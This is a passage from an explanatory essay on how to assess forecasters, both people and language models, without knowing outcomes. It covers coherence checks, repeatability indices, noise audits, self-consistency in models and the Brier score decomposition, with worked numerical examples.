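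Paleka and colleagues imagine instead that the forecaster runs a market and lets a trader change its prices. A trader who moves the price of a claim from q to p earns log(p/q) if the claim is true and log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) if it is false, using natural logarithms. Against the forecaster with 0.6 and 0.6, the best plan is to move both prices to 0.5. The trader loses 0.182 on whichever claim turns out true, since log(0.5/0.6) = −0.182, and gains 0.223 on the false one, since log(0.5/0.4) = 0.223. The guaranteed profit is 0.041. For a claim with credence a and a negation with credence b, the formula is

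−2 log[√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)]

The two measures can disagree about which of two forecasters is less coherent.

| Credence in the claim | Credence in its negation | Andrews and Sarkar's measure | Paleka and colleagues' measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.041 |
| 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.057 |

For a claim and its negation, Andrews and Sarkar's measure depends only on how far the two credences are from adding up to 1. The logarithmic market also responds to ratios. Credences of 0.89 in a claim and 0.01 in its negation miss 1 by 0.1, as do credences of 0.5 and 0.6. But 0.89 implies a chance of 0.11 for the negation, eleven times the stated 0.01, and Paleka and colleagues find it counterintuitive to treat the first pair as no worse than the second. The better measure depends on how someone will use the forecasts. An insurer who charges for flood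 cover in proportion to the risk would set premiums eleven times too high or too low, whereas the difference would barely matter to someone making a single even-money bet.

The measures also combine contradictions differently. Andrews and Sarkar score a whole set of answers at once by the size of the largest repair, so a single bad contradiction can determine the score. Paleka and colleagues average over hundreds of small groups, so frequent minor contradictions count as well. They treat a group as failing once the profit reaches 0.01, the level in the first row of the table. They also use a noise-based measure, which compares the misfit with the random error expected from a forecaster who estimates each probability from a limited number of simulations.

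### Evidence from people

For decades, most studies that compared people's coherence with their accuracy found only a weak link, but the scoring may have hidden a stronger one. In some of these studies, coherence errors in opposite directions canceled out, while accuracy errors always added up. Suppose someone assigns a probability of 0.7 to a claim and 0.7 to its negation, then 0.3 to another claim and 0.3 to its negation. The sums are 1.4 and 0.6, which average 1, so a measure based on the average would rate this person as perfectly coherent. Yet the person's Brier score is 0.29, worse than the 0.25 for always answering 0.5. In a small sample, a few people like this could hide a real correlation. Several more recent studies have found a correlation between coherence and accuracy.

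The best-known data on human forecasting could not show whether coherence predicts accuracy. The data came from a large tournament on world politics run by the Good Judgment Project, whose website forced each person's probabilities on a question to add up to 100%. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, point out that this left no incoherence to measure, and that in such cases researchers can test people's coherence separately.

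In *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*, Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025) developed the Coherence Forecasting Scale, a questionnaire that tests how well people understand and apply rules of probability, such as the rule that the chances of an event happening and not happening add up to 1. In three tournaments that paid for accuracy, people who scored higher on the scale forecast more accurately. The scale predicted accuracy better than any other psychological or demographic measure in the study.

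In an earlier sample, Ho and Budescu (2020) gave the scale to 243 members of Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Scores correlated at −0.41 with forecasting error, more strongly than numeracy or a test of whether people question their first intuition. Squaring −0.41 gives 0.17, so differences in coherence scores accounted for about a sixth of the variation in error. That is a strong result for a short questionnaire, but plenty of coherent people still forecast badly. People who retook the scale a week later got similar but not identical scores, with correlations between 0.66 and 0.76.

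A questionnaire of this kind tests whether people agree with accepted rules, whereas Fluri and Paleka's checks test whether a forecaster's own answers are consistent with each other. People may know that the probabilities of an event and its complement must add up to 1 and still give the event 0.6 when asked in March and its complement 0.6 when asked in April.

Karvetski and colleagues (2013) used *coherence weighting* in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*. They measured how far each person's forecasts on several related questions lay from the nearest coherent set, and gave more weight in the group's answer to people whose forecasts lay closer. Accuracy improved by up to 30%. A related technique replaces each person's forecasts with the nearest coherent ones before averaging. If one person gives a claim and its negation probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and another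 gives them 0.6 and 0.6, the plain average for the claim is 0.70. Replacing the second person's forecasts with 0.5 and 0.5 lowers the average to 0.65, and then giving the first person three times the weight raises it to 0.725.

Fan and colleagues (2019) tested both techniques in *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments*. Weighting helped more on the questions used to calculate the weights than on unrelated ones. This suggests that coherence partly reflects how well a person has thought about a particular topic, so their coherence on some questions may be a weaker reason to trust their answers on unrelated ones.

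Ho and Budescu instead used scores on the questionnaire to select highly coherent people, and averaged only their forecasts. This beat every other method based on forecasters' traits or behavior, including weighting by numeracy. It came second overall, behind a purely statistical way of combining the forecasts.

### Evidence from language models

Fluri and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 380 forecasting questions, which they expanded into 1,220 variants. They called a violation of consistency strong if it exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. On questions and their negations, GPT-3.5 committed strong violations 53% of the time and GPT-4, the more capable model, 11% of the time. GPT-4 was also more consistent when questions were reworded, and when it forecast quantities that can only rise or only fall, such as the world record for the 100 meters. Strong violations of Bayes'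 rule fell only slightly, from 69% with GPT-3.5 to 59% with GPT-4. Randomness in the models' answers explained less than a fifth of the strong violations on reworded questions.

The other tests in the same work show that a highly skilled program can still be incoherent. Leela Chess Zero plays chess better than any human. In positions with no pawns and no castling, rotating the board makes no difference to the game, yet one rotation changed the program's estimate of White's winning chances from 1% to 71%. Large gaps were rare. Letting the program search four times as many positions halved the number of failures, so coherence improved with playing strength, but slowly. When Fluri and colleagues searched for positions that would cause contradictions, they found up to 40 times as many as by random sampling, so passing a random test is weak evidence that a model has no serious contradictions.

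Their bail test found contradictions in decisions that nobody can check against a right answer. They gave GPT-3.5 the records of 1,560 criminal suspects, along with altered versions of each record. In about 5% of cases, the model denied bail on the original record but granted it after the researchers made the record worse.

Paleka and colleagues tested whether coherence predicts accuracy, which Fluri and colleagues had not done. They applied ten checks to forecasters built from models current in 2024. The table gives the correlation between each forecaster's incoherence, on the logarithmic-market measure, and its Brier score. A positive number means less coherent forecasters were less accurate.

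| Check | What coherent credences must satisfy | Forecasting-site questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P and not-P add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of P get the same credence | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If P implies Q, P gets no more than Q | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And | "P and Q" stays within the limits set by P and Q | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | "P or Q" stays within the limits set by P and Q | 0.14 | −0.24 |
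| And-or | P plus Q equals "P and Q" plus "P or Q" | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| But | "P or Q" equals P plus "Q but not P" | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P times "Q given P" equals "P and Q" | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chained conditional | The same rule with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P equals the average of "P given Q" and "P given not-Q", weighted by the credences in Q and not-Q | 0.20 | −0.11 |
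| All ten together | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check predicted accuracy well on both sets of questions. The negation check, the simplest and most familiar, predicted it fairly well on one set, but on the other, better results on the check went with lower accuracy.

A forecaster who answers 0.5 to every question helps to explain the difference. Such a forecaster can pass the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks perfectly without knowing anything. They fail the conditional check, because their credence in "P and Q" should be 0.5 times 0.5, or 0.25, but is 0.5. On the logarithmic-market measure that is a violation of 0.07, seven times the threshold for failure. Only the conditional, chained conditional and "but" checks catch this forecaster, and these three also have the highest correlations on the news questions. Checks that a forecaster can pass without knowing anything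 may be poor at identifying forecasters who know something. The pattern is less clear on the forecasting-site questions, where the correlation for the "but" check was only 0.20.

These correlations come from 14 forecasters on one set of questions and 12 on the other, and several of the forecasters are the same model with and without an instruction to reason step by step. By the usual approximation, a correlation of −0.36 among 12 forecasters is compatible with a true value between about −0.77 and 0.27. For the conditional check, the range is 0.23 to 0.91 on the news questions and 0.76 to 0.97 on the others. The link for that check is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, although it looks somewhat stronger than it is because the check was picked as the best of ten after the results were known. The overall correlations also depend on the measure used, rising from 0.62 and 0.49 to 0.85 and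 0.66 with the noise-based measure.

Paleka and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from an earlier study by Raj and colleagues, which found little or no correlation between giving the same answer to paraphrased questions and answering correctly on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. A model that has learned a misconception can give the same wrong answer to every paraphrase.

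Andrews and Sarkar compared 15 newer models on a narrower task. They showed each model 60 days of a stock's returns without naming the company, and asked for the chance that the next day's return would fall in various ranges. They repeated this for 100 combinations of stock and date between August and December 2025. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, since nobody can predict daily returns well. The models' rankings by guaranteed profit and by Brier score had a correlation of 0.91.

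Coherence also distinguished far more pairs of models than accuracy did, with 101 of the 105 possible pairs differing reliably in coherence and 32 in accuracy. This makes coherence an attractive way to compare models quickly, provided that differences in coherence reflect differences in accuracy.

Part of the link between coherence and accuracy is mathematical. As the previous section explained, moving incoherent credences to the nearest coherent ones lowers their summed squared error by at least the square of the distance moved. A profit of 0.199 means that at least one credence needed a correction of about 0.2, which would lower the summed squared error by at least 0.04, or about 0.003 per question across 14 questions. That would be about a seventh of the gap between the best and worst Brier scores. The true share could be larger, because the profit reflects only the largest correction.

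Memory may explain some of the remaining correlation. Several of the models finished training after the dates in the test, so they may have seen what the stocks did. A model that remembered the outcomes would be perfectly accurate and perfectly coherent without any reasoning, which would strengthen the correlation. Andrews and Sarkar chose GPT-OSS-120B for most of their further experiments because its developers had released it before the test period began.

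Some of those experiments show how easily a model's coherence changes. Andrews and Sarkar added a short note from the person requesting the forecast, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way." Most of the notes made the answers significantly less coherent, and some raised the guaranteed profit about tenfold. The two that reduced coherence most were an optimistic remark and a confession of ignorance followed by a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. A hunch like that could pull every answer towards 0.7, so the probabilities of an event and its complement would no longer add up to 1. Even relevant information could reduce coherence. A news headline about the company lowered it, while a count of how often past returns had fallen in each range raised it. Averaging five answers to the same question helped only slightly, because 95% of the answers were identical all five times.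 Andrews and Sarkar have not shown that the 15 models would keep the same order under different prompts.

Judgments that are coherent on their own can also be incoherent when combined. Suppose a model gives stock A a 0.6 chance of rising and a 0.4 chance of not rising. When asked about A and B together, it gives 0.25 to each of the four combinations. Each set of answers is coherent, but the second implies that A has a 0.5 chance of rising, which contradicts the first. Andrews and Sarkar found that adding questions about two stocks jointly raised the guaranteed profit by 0.0024 on average, which is more than GPT-OSS-120B's score on single stocks. Asking more questions can raise this measure but never lower it, so they also compared sets of equal size, and the sets with tighter logical connections still produced more incoherence. A model that passes separate tests on interest rates and on unemployment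 may therefore give incoherent answers when asked how the two will move together.

Measuring coherence doesn't require knowing outcomes, so Andrews and Sarkar could also ask about single trading days two, five and ten years ahead. GPT-OSS-120B's guaranteed profits on these questions were between 0.007 and 0.008, more than three times the next-day figure, though the questions were also more complicated. Nobody yet knows whether coherence is still linked to accuracy in forecasts that far ahead.

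FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* reports that forecasting agents that search for information before answering now rarely fail simple logical checks. FutureSearch, which builds such agents, looked for subtler faults in nine of them. In one example, an agent gives an 8% chance that Russia will invade a European country other than Ukraine and a 7% chance that it will invade Austria. These numbers break no law of probability, but they imply a 7-in-8 chance that Russia will invade Austria if it invades any other European country. A language model reviewed each agent's forecasts and corrected such faults, and FutureSearch measured incoherence by how much the forecasts changed. The average change per question was 0.96 percentage points for the most accurate agent and 2.04 for the least accurate. Across all nine agents, the rank correlation between coherence and accuracy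 was 0.85.

This result covers current systems and 1,430 questions, but the score measures more than coherence. A reviewer must know something about Russia and Austria to see that the pair of forecasts is absurd. An agent may therefore score well partly because it agrees with a well-informed reviewer, and that agreement would predict accuracy even if coherence did not.

### Is it only general ability?

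Better reasoners may be both more coherent and more accurate without either causing the other. In people, coherence overlaps with general ability. Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, gave 170 people the Coherence Forecasting Scale along with many other tests. Scores on the scale correlated at 0.47 with a well-known test of reasoning about visual patterns and at 0.45 with a test of abstract reasoning. The average of all 20 test scores correlated at −0.70 with forecasting error, a much stronger correlation than the −0.41 that Ho and Budescu found for coherence alone in a different sample.

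A rough calculation shows how much the overlap could matter. Suppose the visual-pattern test had a correlation of −0.5 with forecasting error. Coherence has a correlation of −0.41 with error and 0.47 with the pattern test, so among people with the same pattern-test score, the correlation between coherence and error would be about −0.23. Coherence would still predict accuracy, but about half as strongly.

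There is some direct evidence that skill with probabilities matters separately from intelligence. Himmelstein and colleagues (2024) found in *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* that sensitivity to base rates and skill at Bayesian reasoning predicted accuracy even after they controlled for traditional measures of intelligence. Those skills are closely related to coherence, but they also involve using evidence correctly, which a coherent dogmatist does not do.

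For language models, Paleka and colleagues compared coherence with results on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Error rates on the exam correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 and 0.38 on the two sets of questions, compared with 0.62 and 0.49 for all ten coherence checks together. The correlations for coherence were slightly stronger on both sets, but with so few forecasters the differences could easily be chance. The conditional check's correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 are harder to explain by general ability as the exam measures it.

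A better test would change a forecaster's coherence and nothing else. FutureSearch's repairs come close to this. They improved the Brier scores of all nine agents, four of them by more than chance would explain. But the largest improvement was only 0.003, and the reviewer may have added knowledge as well as coherence. The more mechanical repairs by Paleka and colleagues, mentioned in the first section, produced no reliable gain.

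If able reasoners are both coherent and accurate, coherence is a useful sign of accuracy, and someone who only wants to know whom to trust can often ignore why the two go together. The reason matters when the reasoners being compared are about equally able. Among schoolchildren of all ages, taller children know more words because height and vocabulary both increase with age, but among ten-year-olds, height barely predicts vocabulary. The studies of language models are like the comparison across all ages, since they compare weak models with strong ones. They also contain fewer independent cases than they seem to, because models from one developer tend to resemble one another, and ten of Andrews and Sarkar's 15 models came from OpenAI or Anthropic.

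A person choosing an AI forecaster is usually comparing several of the best, and the evidence doesn't show whether coherence can rank those by accuracy. In FutureSearch's ranking, the four agents behind the leader had Brier scores within 0.004 of one another. The 1,430 questions were too few to show which of the four was most accurate, so they were also too few to show whether coherence ranked them correctly.

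## Repeatability and discrimination across cases

Someone can contradict themselves on a single question by answering it one way on Monday and another way on Friday. *Repeatability*, which many authors call consistency, means giving the same judgment when the same case returns. *Discrimination* means giving different judgments to cases that differ.

Neither repeatability nor discrimination is much use without the other. A doctor who puts every patient's risk of heart failure at 50% is perfectly repeatable, but patients learn nothing from the number. A doctor who picks numbers at random gives different patients different estimates, but would also give the same patient a different estimate next week. Judgments are informative only if they vary more between cases than they do when the same case is judged again.

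### The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index

Shanteau, Weiss and colleagues (2002), in *Performance-based assessment of expertise*, proposed to identify experts by these two properties. They combined them in a ratio, which also bears the name of the statistician William Cochran because he had used a similar one to compare measuring instruments. For k cases, each judged r times, the index is

CWS = [r × Σ(case average − overall average)² / (k − 1)] / [Σ(judgment − case average)² / (k(r − 1))]

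The numerator measures how much the judgments vary between cases, and the denominator how much they vary between repeats of one case. Suppose two doctors each rate three patients' risk twice, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 20, 30 | 45, 55 | 70, 80 | 25 |
| Doctor B | 30, 50 | 60, 40 | 50, 70 | 1 |

Doctor A's averages for the patients are 25, 50 and 75, so the top of the ratio is 2 × (25² + 0² + 25²)/2 = 1,250. Each of the six ratings lies 5 points from that patient's average, so the bottom is 6 × 5²/3 = 50, and the index is 25. Doctor B's averages are 40, 50 and 60, and each rating lies 10 points from its average. The top and bottom are both 200, so the index is 1. Someone who answers at random also scores about 1 over many cases. The doctor who always says 50 has no score, because the ratio is 0 divided by 0.

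The formula doesn't use the right answers. Adding 20 to all of Doctor A's ratings leaves the index at 25, and so does subtracting every rating from 100, even though that would put the sickest patient last. The index also depends on the cases. Any doctor would score low on three patients who barely differed, so the index can fairly compare only people who judged the same cases.

Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, checked the index against known accuracy. Twelve experienced golfers each putted 42 balls towards a mark on a mat, from nine points between 1.2 and 1.5 meters away. The researchers calculated the index only from how far each ball rolled, without using the position of the mark. The golfers' ranking on the index had a correlation of 0.68 with their ranking by how close their balls stopped to the mark.

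In a second experiment, 20 students added and multiplied numbers they had seen for three to five seconds. The correlation between the index and accuracy was 0.46. With so few people, both experiments give only rough figures. By the usual approximation, the true correlations could lie between about 0.2 and 0.9 for golf and between 0 and 0.75 for arithmetic. If the two really differ, feedback may explain why. Golfers can see when they keep hitting the ball too far, and correct it. The students did not learn the answers during the test, so someone who always rounded down could keep doing so without affecting their repeatability.

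The index was less useful for comparing tasks. One of the best students scored 3.2 multiplying two-digit numbers and 15.6 multiplying three-digit numbers, although the errors on the three-digit problems were much larger.

Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) provide some evidence from forecasting in *How generalizable is good judgment?* They compared "superforecasters", the most accurate 2% of participants in a series of tournaments on world politics, with less accurate forecasters and undergraduates. All three groups gave the probability they thought phrases such as "likely" expressed in statements about different events. People counted as consistent if they gave a phrase much the same number whatever the event, and as discriminating if they put "almost certain" far above "almost impossible". The superforecasters matched or beat the other groups on both measures. However, the study only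 loosely tests repeatability, because nobody judged the same statement twice, and the superforecasters had also worked in teams.

### Measuring scatter without the target

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein use a shooting range in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error* to explain why a judge can measure repeatability without knowing the right answers. One team's shots cluster tightly around the bull's-eye. Another team's shots cluster just as tightly somewhere else, which illustrates *bias*. A third team's shots are scattered, which illustrates *noise*. Someone looking at the back of the target sees the holes but not the bull's-eye. They cannot tell the accurate team from the biased one, but they can easily pick out the noisy one.

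The same holds for numbers. The error in any single judgment is the average error (the bias) plus the distance of that judgment from the reasoner's own average. Squaring this sum and averaging over many judgments produces a cross term, but the term is zero because distances from an average cancel out. What remains is

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose a doctor rates the same patient's risk on four occasions at 62, 66, 70 and 74, when the evidence supports 60. The errors are 2, 6, 10 and 14, and their mean square is 84. The average rating is 68, so the bias is 8 and its square is 64. The ratings lie 6, 2, 2 and 6 points from their average, so the squared noise is 20. The squared bias and squared noise add up to the mean squared error, 64 + 20 = 84.

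We can calculate the 20 without knowing that the evidence supports 60. It is the lowest mean squared error these four ratings could have, whatever the right answer is. But repeated judgments don't set an upper limit on the error. If the evidence supported a risk of 10, the same ratings would have a mean squared error of 58² + 20 = 3,384. A reasoner with poor repeatability must therefore be inaccurate, but one with good repeatability may be inaccurate too.

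A prison sentence may have no true value to measure bias from, so the equation does not apply. Scatter still matters, because a defendant who gets five years has a grievance if the same judge would have given three on another day.

Organizations can measure scatter with a *noise audit*, in which many of their professionals judge the same cases separately. Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016), in *Noise*, describe a financial firm that discovered its problem by accident when a customer sent one application to two of its offices and got very different quotes. According to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem With 'Noise'*, Kahneman gave a series of cases to 48 underwriters at a large insurance company in 2015, after its executives had predicted differences of about 10%. The audit measured the gap between two people's figures as a percentage of the average of the two. strategy+business'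 *How noisy is your company* reports a median gap of 55%, equivalent to quotes of $7,250 and $12,750. The median gap was 43% for the claims adjusters, who estimate what a claim will cost.

These figures cover several kinds of noise. Some underwriters generally charge more than others, and some react unusually to particular customers. An underwriter may also quote the same customer differently on different days, which strategy+business calls *occasion noise*. Only this last kind is a failure of repeatability, and measuring it requires giving the same person the same case again.

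Skånér, Strender and Bring measured repeatability in 1998 with 27 Swedish general practitioners. The doctors read 45 descriptions based on real patients and estimated each patient's probability of heart failure. Five of the descriptions appeared twice. Mellers and colleagues report that a doctor's two estimates for the same description differed by no more than 10 points in 62% of cases, by 11 to 20 points in 25%, and by more than 20 points in 13%. When two estimates are more than 20 points apart, at least one must be more than 10 points from whatever probability the description supports.

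Skånér (2004), in *Diagnosing heart failure in primary health care*, nevertheless concluded that the doctors were consistent with themselves, and stressed how widely they differed from one another. Both readings fit the figures. Most doctors roughly repeated their estimates, but a patient among the 13% could have received quite different advice on another day.

In a later study by the same group, general practitioners, cardiologists and medical students judged 40 patients whose diagnoses specialists had established by thorough investigation. Skånér used statistics to work out how much weight each participant gave to each piece of information. About a third relied mainly on the size of the heart, and they diagnosed more accurately than those who relied mainly on fluid in the lungs or who spread the weight more evenly. A participant could follow any of these strategies with perfect repeatability,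 so a test of repeatability would not have identified the most accurate strategy.

Repeating a case tests consistency only if people do not recognize it. Otherwise they may repeat their earlier answer, as many of Baron and Hershey's students did when they rated the same operation twice. Weiss and colleagues add that some tasks can sensibly be done only once, and that the tester has to assume that nothing relevant has changed between trials. A doctor who reads a textbook between two estimates may have good reason to change the answer.

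### Repeated answers from language models

Language models are easier to test because a new session normally carries no memory of the last one, so a tester can ask the same question 50 times. The answers can differ because models usually choose each word partly at random. A tester can switch the randomness off, which makes a model almost perfectly repeatable, but the tester then can't see how close it was to giving another answer.

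Developers often take the most common of several answers from a model, a method known as *self-consistency*. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) attributes the method to Wang and colleagues, who reasoned that many routes lead to the right answer of a hard problem, while mistakes lead to different wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. With enough samples, the right answer will almost certainly be the most common. If the model instead gives a single wrong answer the other 60% of the time, that answer will be the most common, and drawing more samples makes this more certain.

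Disagreement is informative in either case. If a model gives its most common answer to a question 60% of the time, it can be right at most 60% of the time on that question. Agreement is harder to interpret, and several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how far people can rely on it.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed 265,000 answers that three OpenAI models from 2025 gave to competition mathematics problems and four-option, graduate-level science questions. Each question was asked 50 times. The correlation between how often a model agreed with itself and whether its most common answer was right ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59. It was higher in mathematics, where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, so wrong answers are less likely to coincide.

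GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models, gave the most consistent answers, but its consistency improved its accuracy the least. On the science questions, at least 80% of its answers matched in 77% of cases, and the shared answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The corresponding error rate was 28% for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini when it reasoned step by step. The students wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions, so Ding repeated part of the test on 48 questions with fixed versions. GPT-4.1 was again more consistent than the smaller model but no more accurate.

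Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that a model repeats in all 15 further samples, which they call self-consistent errors. They compared Qwen and Llama models of different sizes on science and trivia questions. A detector based on disagreement between samples could not find these errors, almost by definition, because there is no disagreement to detect. With one Llama model, it rated a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one 88% of the time when the errors varied from sample to sample, but 46% of the time when they were self-consistent, which is no better than guessing. More worryingly, errors that varied became much rarer in larger models while self-consistent errors did not, so self-consistent errors make up a growing share of what larger models get wrong.

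*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports the same pattern in stronger models, comparing five answers to each of 77 official questions from the American law school admission test. The leading models gave five identical answers to between 92% and 97% of the questions, and they repeated their few errors all five times. On a larger set of 1,037 questions, taking GPT-5's most common answer instead of its first corrected only 18 answers. Small models gave five identical answers to fewer than half of the questions in that set, and taking their most common answer raised their scores by 4 to 5 points. For the leading models, agreement does little to identify errors. Five identical answers to one of these questions are very likely right, but mainly because nearly all of the models' answers are.

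Reasoning before answering seems to be partly why models repeat the same wrong answers. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) compared each of two Qwen3 models with itself, answering with and without a chain of reasoning. Althoubi measured the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem would match. This probability was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons, typically by about 0.13. For the larger model, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49 on one set of mathematics problems. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, and the share of problems they got wrong more than half the time fell from 37% to 14% on average.

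A model's wording can also become more repeatable as its accuracy falls. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026), models tracked things like warehouse stock over 100 turns of conversation. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 0.61 in the first five turns to 0.08 in the last twenty, while the similarity in wording between its repeated replies rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Agreement between its final answers also fell, from 0.79 to 0.64, but far less than accuracy. Şenol suggests that the model settles on a mistaken record of the stock and then reasons from it in the same way each time. Its accuracy stayed at about 0.65 when a correct summary replaced the conversation.

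Repeatability is still a problem on longer tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports only modest consistency when AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, attempt the same task several times. They tend to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order, and larger models are often less consistent than smaller ones. Repeating these tasks can therefore still reveal a good deal of unreliability, while repeating exam questions reveals little in the leading models.

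Rewording a question can reveal scatter that plain repetition misses. When Ding shuffled the options in a sample of the multiple-choice questions, the accuracy of the most common answer fell from 0.50 to 0.29, so some of the agreement had been on a position in the list rather than on an answer. *Latent Coherence* (2026) describes how to separate the effects of wording from lasting faults by asking for the same probabilities in three wordings and checking each set against a law of probability. For example, the probabilities of an event and its complement should add up to 1. If the three totals are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, the errors come from the wording, but if they are 1.09, 1.10 and 1.11, the model has a lasting fault. Because the correct total is known, the tester can measure bias in the total as well as noise, but not bias in the individual probabilities.

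### A reliable judge of the wrong thing

Suppose a personnel officer believes that people with wide faces are dishonest. The officer rates the honesty of three applicants from files that include photographs, then rates them again a month later. The applicant with the widest face gets 10 and then 12, the middle one gets 50 both times, and the one with the narrowest face gets 90 and then 88. The officer's index is about 2,280, compared with 25 for Doctor A, because face width is easy to measure and the officer's ratings barely change. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that relying on an irrelevant feature can produce a high index in this way.

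Huynh (2026), in *Consistency Without Alignment*, found something similar in language models. In a task taken from a board game, a model was given a secret pair of objects, such as a grapefruit and a faucet. It had to help a partner pick out the pair from 100 possible pairs by choosing one clue from a fixed list, such as "about the size of a football". Huynh calculated which clue described each pair best, which one would help the partner most, and how well a random choice would do. Seven models, each scored in three ways, gave 21 results. In all 21, the model's choice of clue depended reliably on the objects, but in 8 of them its choices were statistically no different from random ones in how well they suited the task.

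A tester can expose the personnel officer by swapping the photographs between files and changing nothing else. If the ratings follow the photographs, the officer is judging faces. The tester can also put the same photograph on files with very different employment records and references. The officer will then give them all nearly the same rating, and the huge index will disappear. Fluri and colleagues' bail test, which altered criminal records, worked on the same principle. Skånér's statistical weights are an alternative when nobody can alter the cases, but they may mislead if the applicants with narrow faces also have better references.

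The tester can do all this without knowing which applicants are honest, but must know that references matter and the width of a face does not. People sometimes disagree about what matters. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe an astrologer who reasons consistently about the stars and human behavior but whose predictions are unrelated to what happens. Changing the birth dates would change the astrologer's predictions, and a believer would say that it should. To persuade the believer otherwise, the tester would have to compare the predictions with what happened.

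## Calibration and what it can show without the answers

Comparing an astrologer's predictions with events is simplest when the predictions come with probabilities. A forecaster is well *calibrated* if claims held with confidence p are true a fraction p of the time. For example, it should rain on 30% of the days that a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain.

Forecasts can be well calibrated without being useful. Suppose it rains on 30 of 100 days, and Ann gives a 30% chance of rain every day. Ben says 90% on 20 days, 18 of which turn out wet, and 15% on the other 80, 12 of which turn out wet. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only Ben's forecasts help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. Carla sorts the days exactly as Ben does, but she is poorly calibrated because she says 100% where he says 90% and 5% where he says 15%.

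### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score separates these differences once we group the forecasts by their stated probability. Suppose there are N forecasts, and group k contains nₖ of them. Let fₖ be the stated probability in that group, oₖ the fraction of its events that occurred, and o the fraction that occurred overall. Then

Brier score = Σ(nₖ/N)(fₖ − oₖ)² − Σ(nₖ/N)(oₖ − o)² + o(1 − o)

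The first term is the calibration error. The second is *resolution*, which measures how well the forecaster separated events that occurred from those that did not. It resembles discrimination, described in the previous section, but counts only differences that show up in the outcomes. The third term, *uncertainty*, depends only on the events.

| | Stated chances of rain | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
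|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Ben | 90% or 15% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Carla | 100% or 5% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.13 |

Ben's resolution is 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.3)² + 0.8 × (0.15 − 0.3)² = 0.09. Carla is worse calibrated than Ann but much more accurate. Her fault is also easier to repair. Anyone with her record can replace her 100% with 90% and her 5% with 15%, but no change to Ann's single number would show which days will be wet. Zhu and Ebert write in their guide to checking weather forecasts that statistical correction can fix calibration but cannot improve resolution. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* uses the same repair to explain the formula. Correcting Carla's numbers would improve her score by 0.01, which is her calibration error. The corrected forecasts would then beat Ann's by 0.09, which is Carla's resolution.

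Calibration matters most to people who take forecasts at face value. Suppose a builder can cover a site for $100 a day, and rain on an uncovered site does $1,000 of damage. Covering the site pays whenever the chance of rain is above 10%. A builder who trusts Carla leaves the site uncovered on the 80 days when she says 5%. It rains on 12 of them, causing $12,000 of damage, while covering the site on all 80 days would have cost $8,000. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, prove that this kind of avoidable loss is a calibration error, measured by a scoring rule built from the decision. They also prove that forecasts whose calibration error vanishes on the Brier score are calibrated on every bounded proper scoring rule. Resolution depends more on the choice of rule. One perfectly calibrated forecaster can do at least as well as another on the Brier score but worse on a different proper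 rule, so which is more informative can depend on what the forecasts are for.

The split needs plenty of data. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* notes that analysts usually have to round forecasts to group them, and that the resulting estimates are biased. If a forecaster never gives the same number twice, every group contains one forecast, and the formula counts the whole Brier score as calibration error. Small groups can also hide poor calibration. A forecaster whose 90% claims come true only 75% of the time will still get at least 18 right in about one of every 11 sets of 20 claims.

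### A record on other questions

Measuring calibration requires outcomes, so a judge can't measure it on questions whose answers are unknown. The judge can look at the forecaster's record on other questions, but then has to decide how far that record applies to these.

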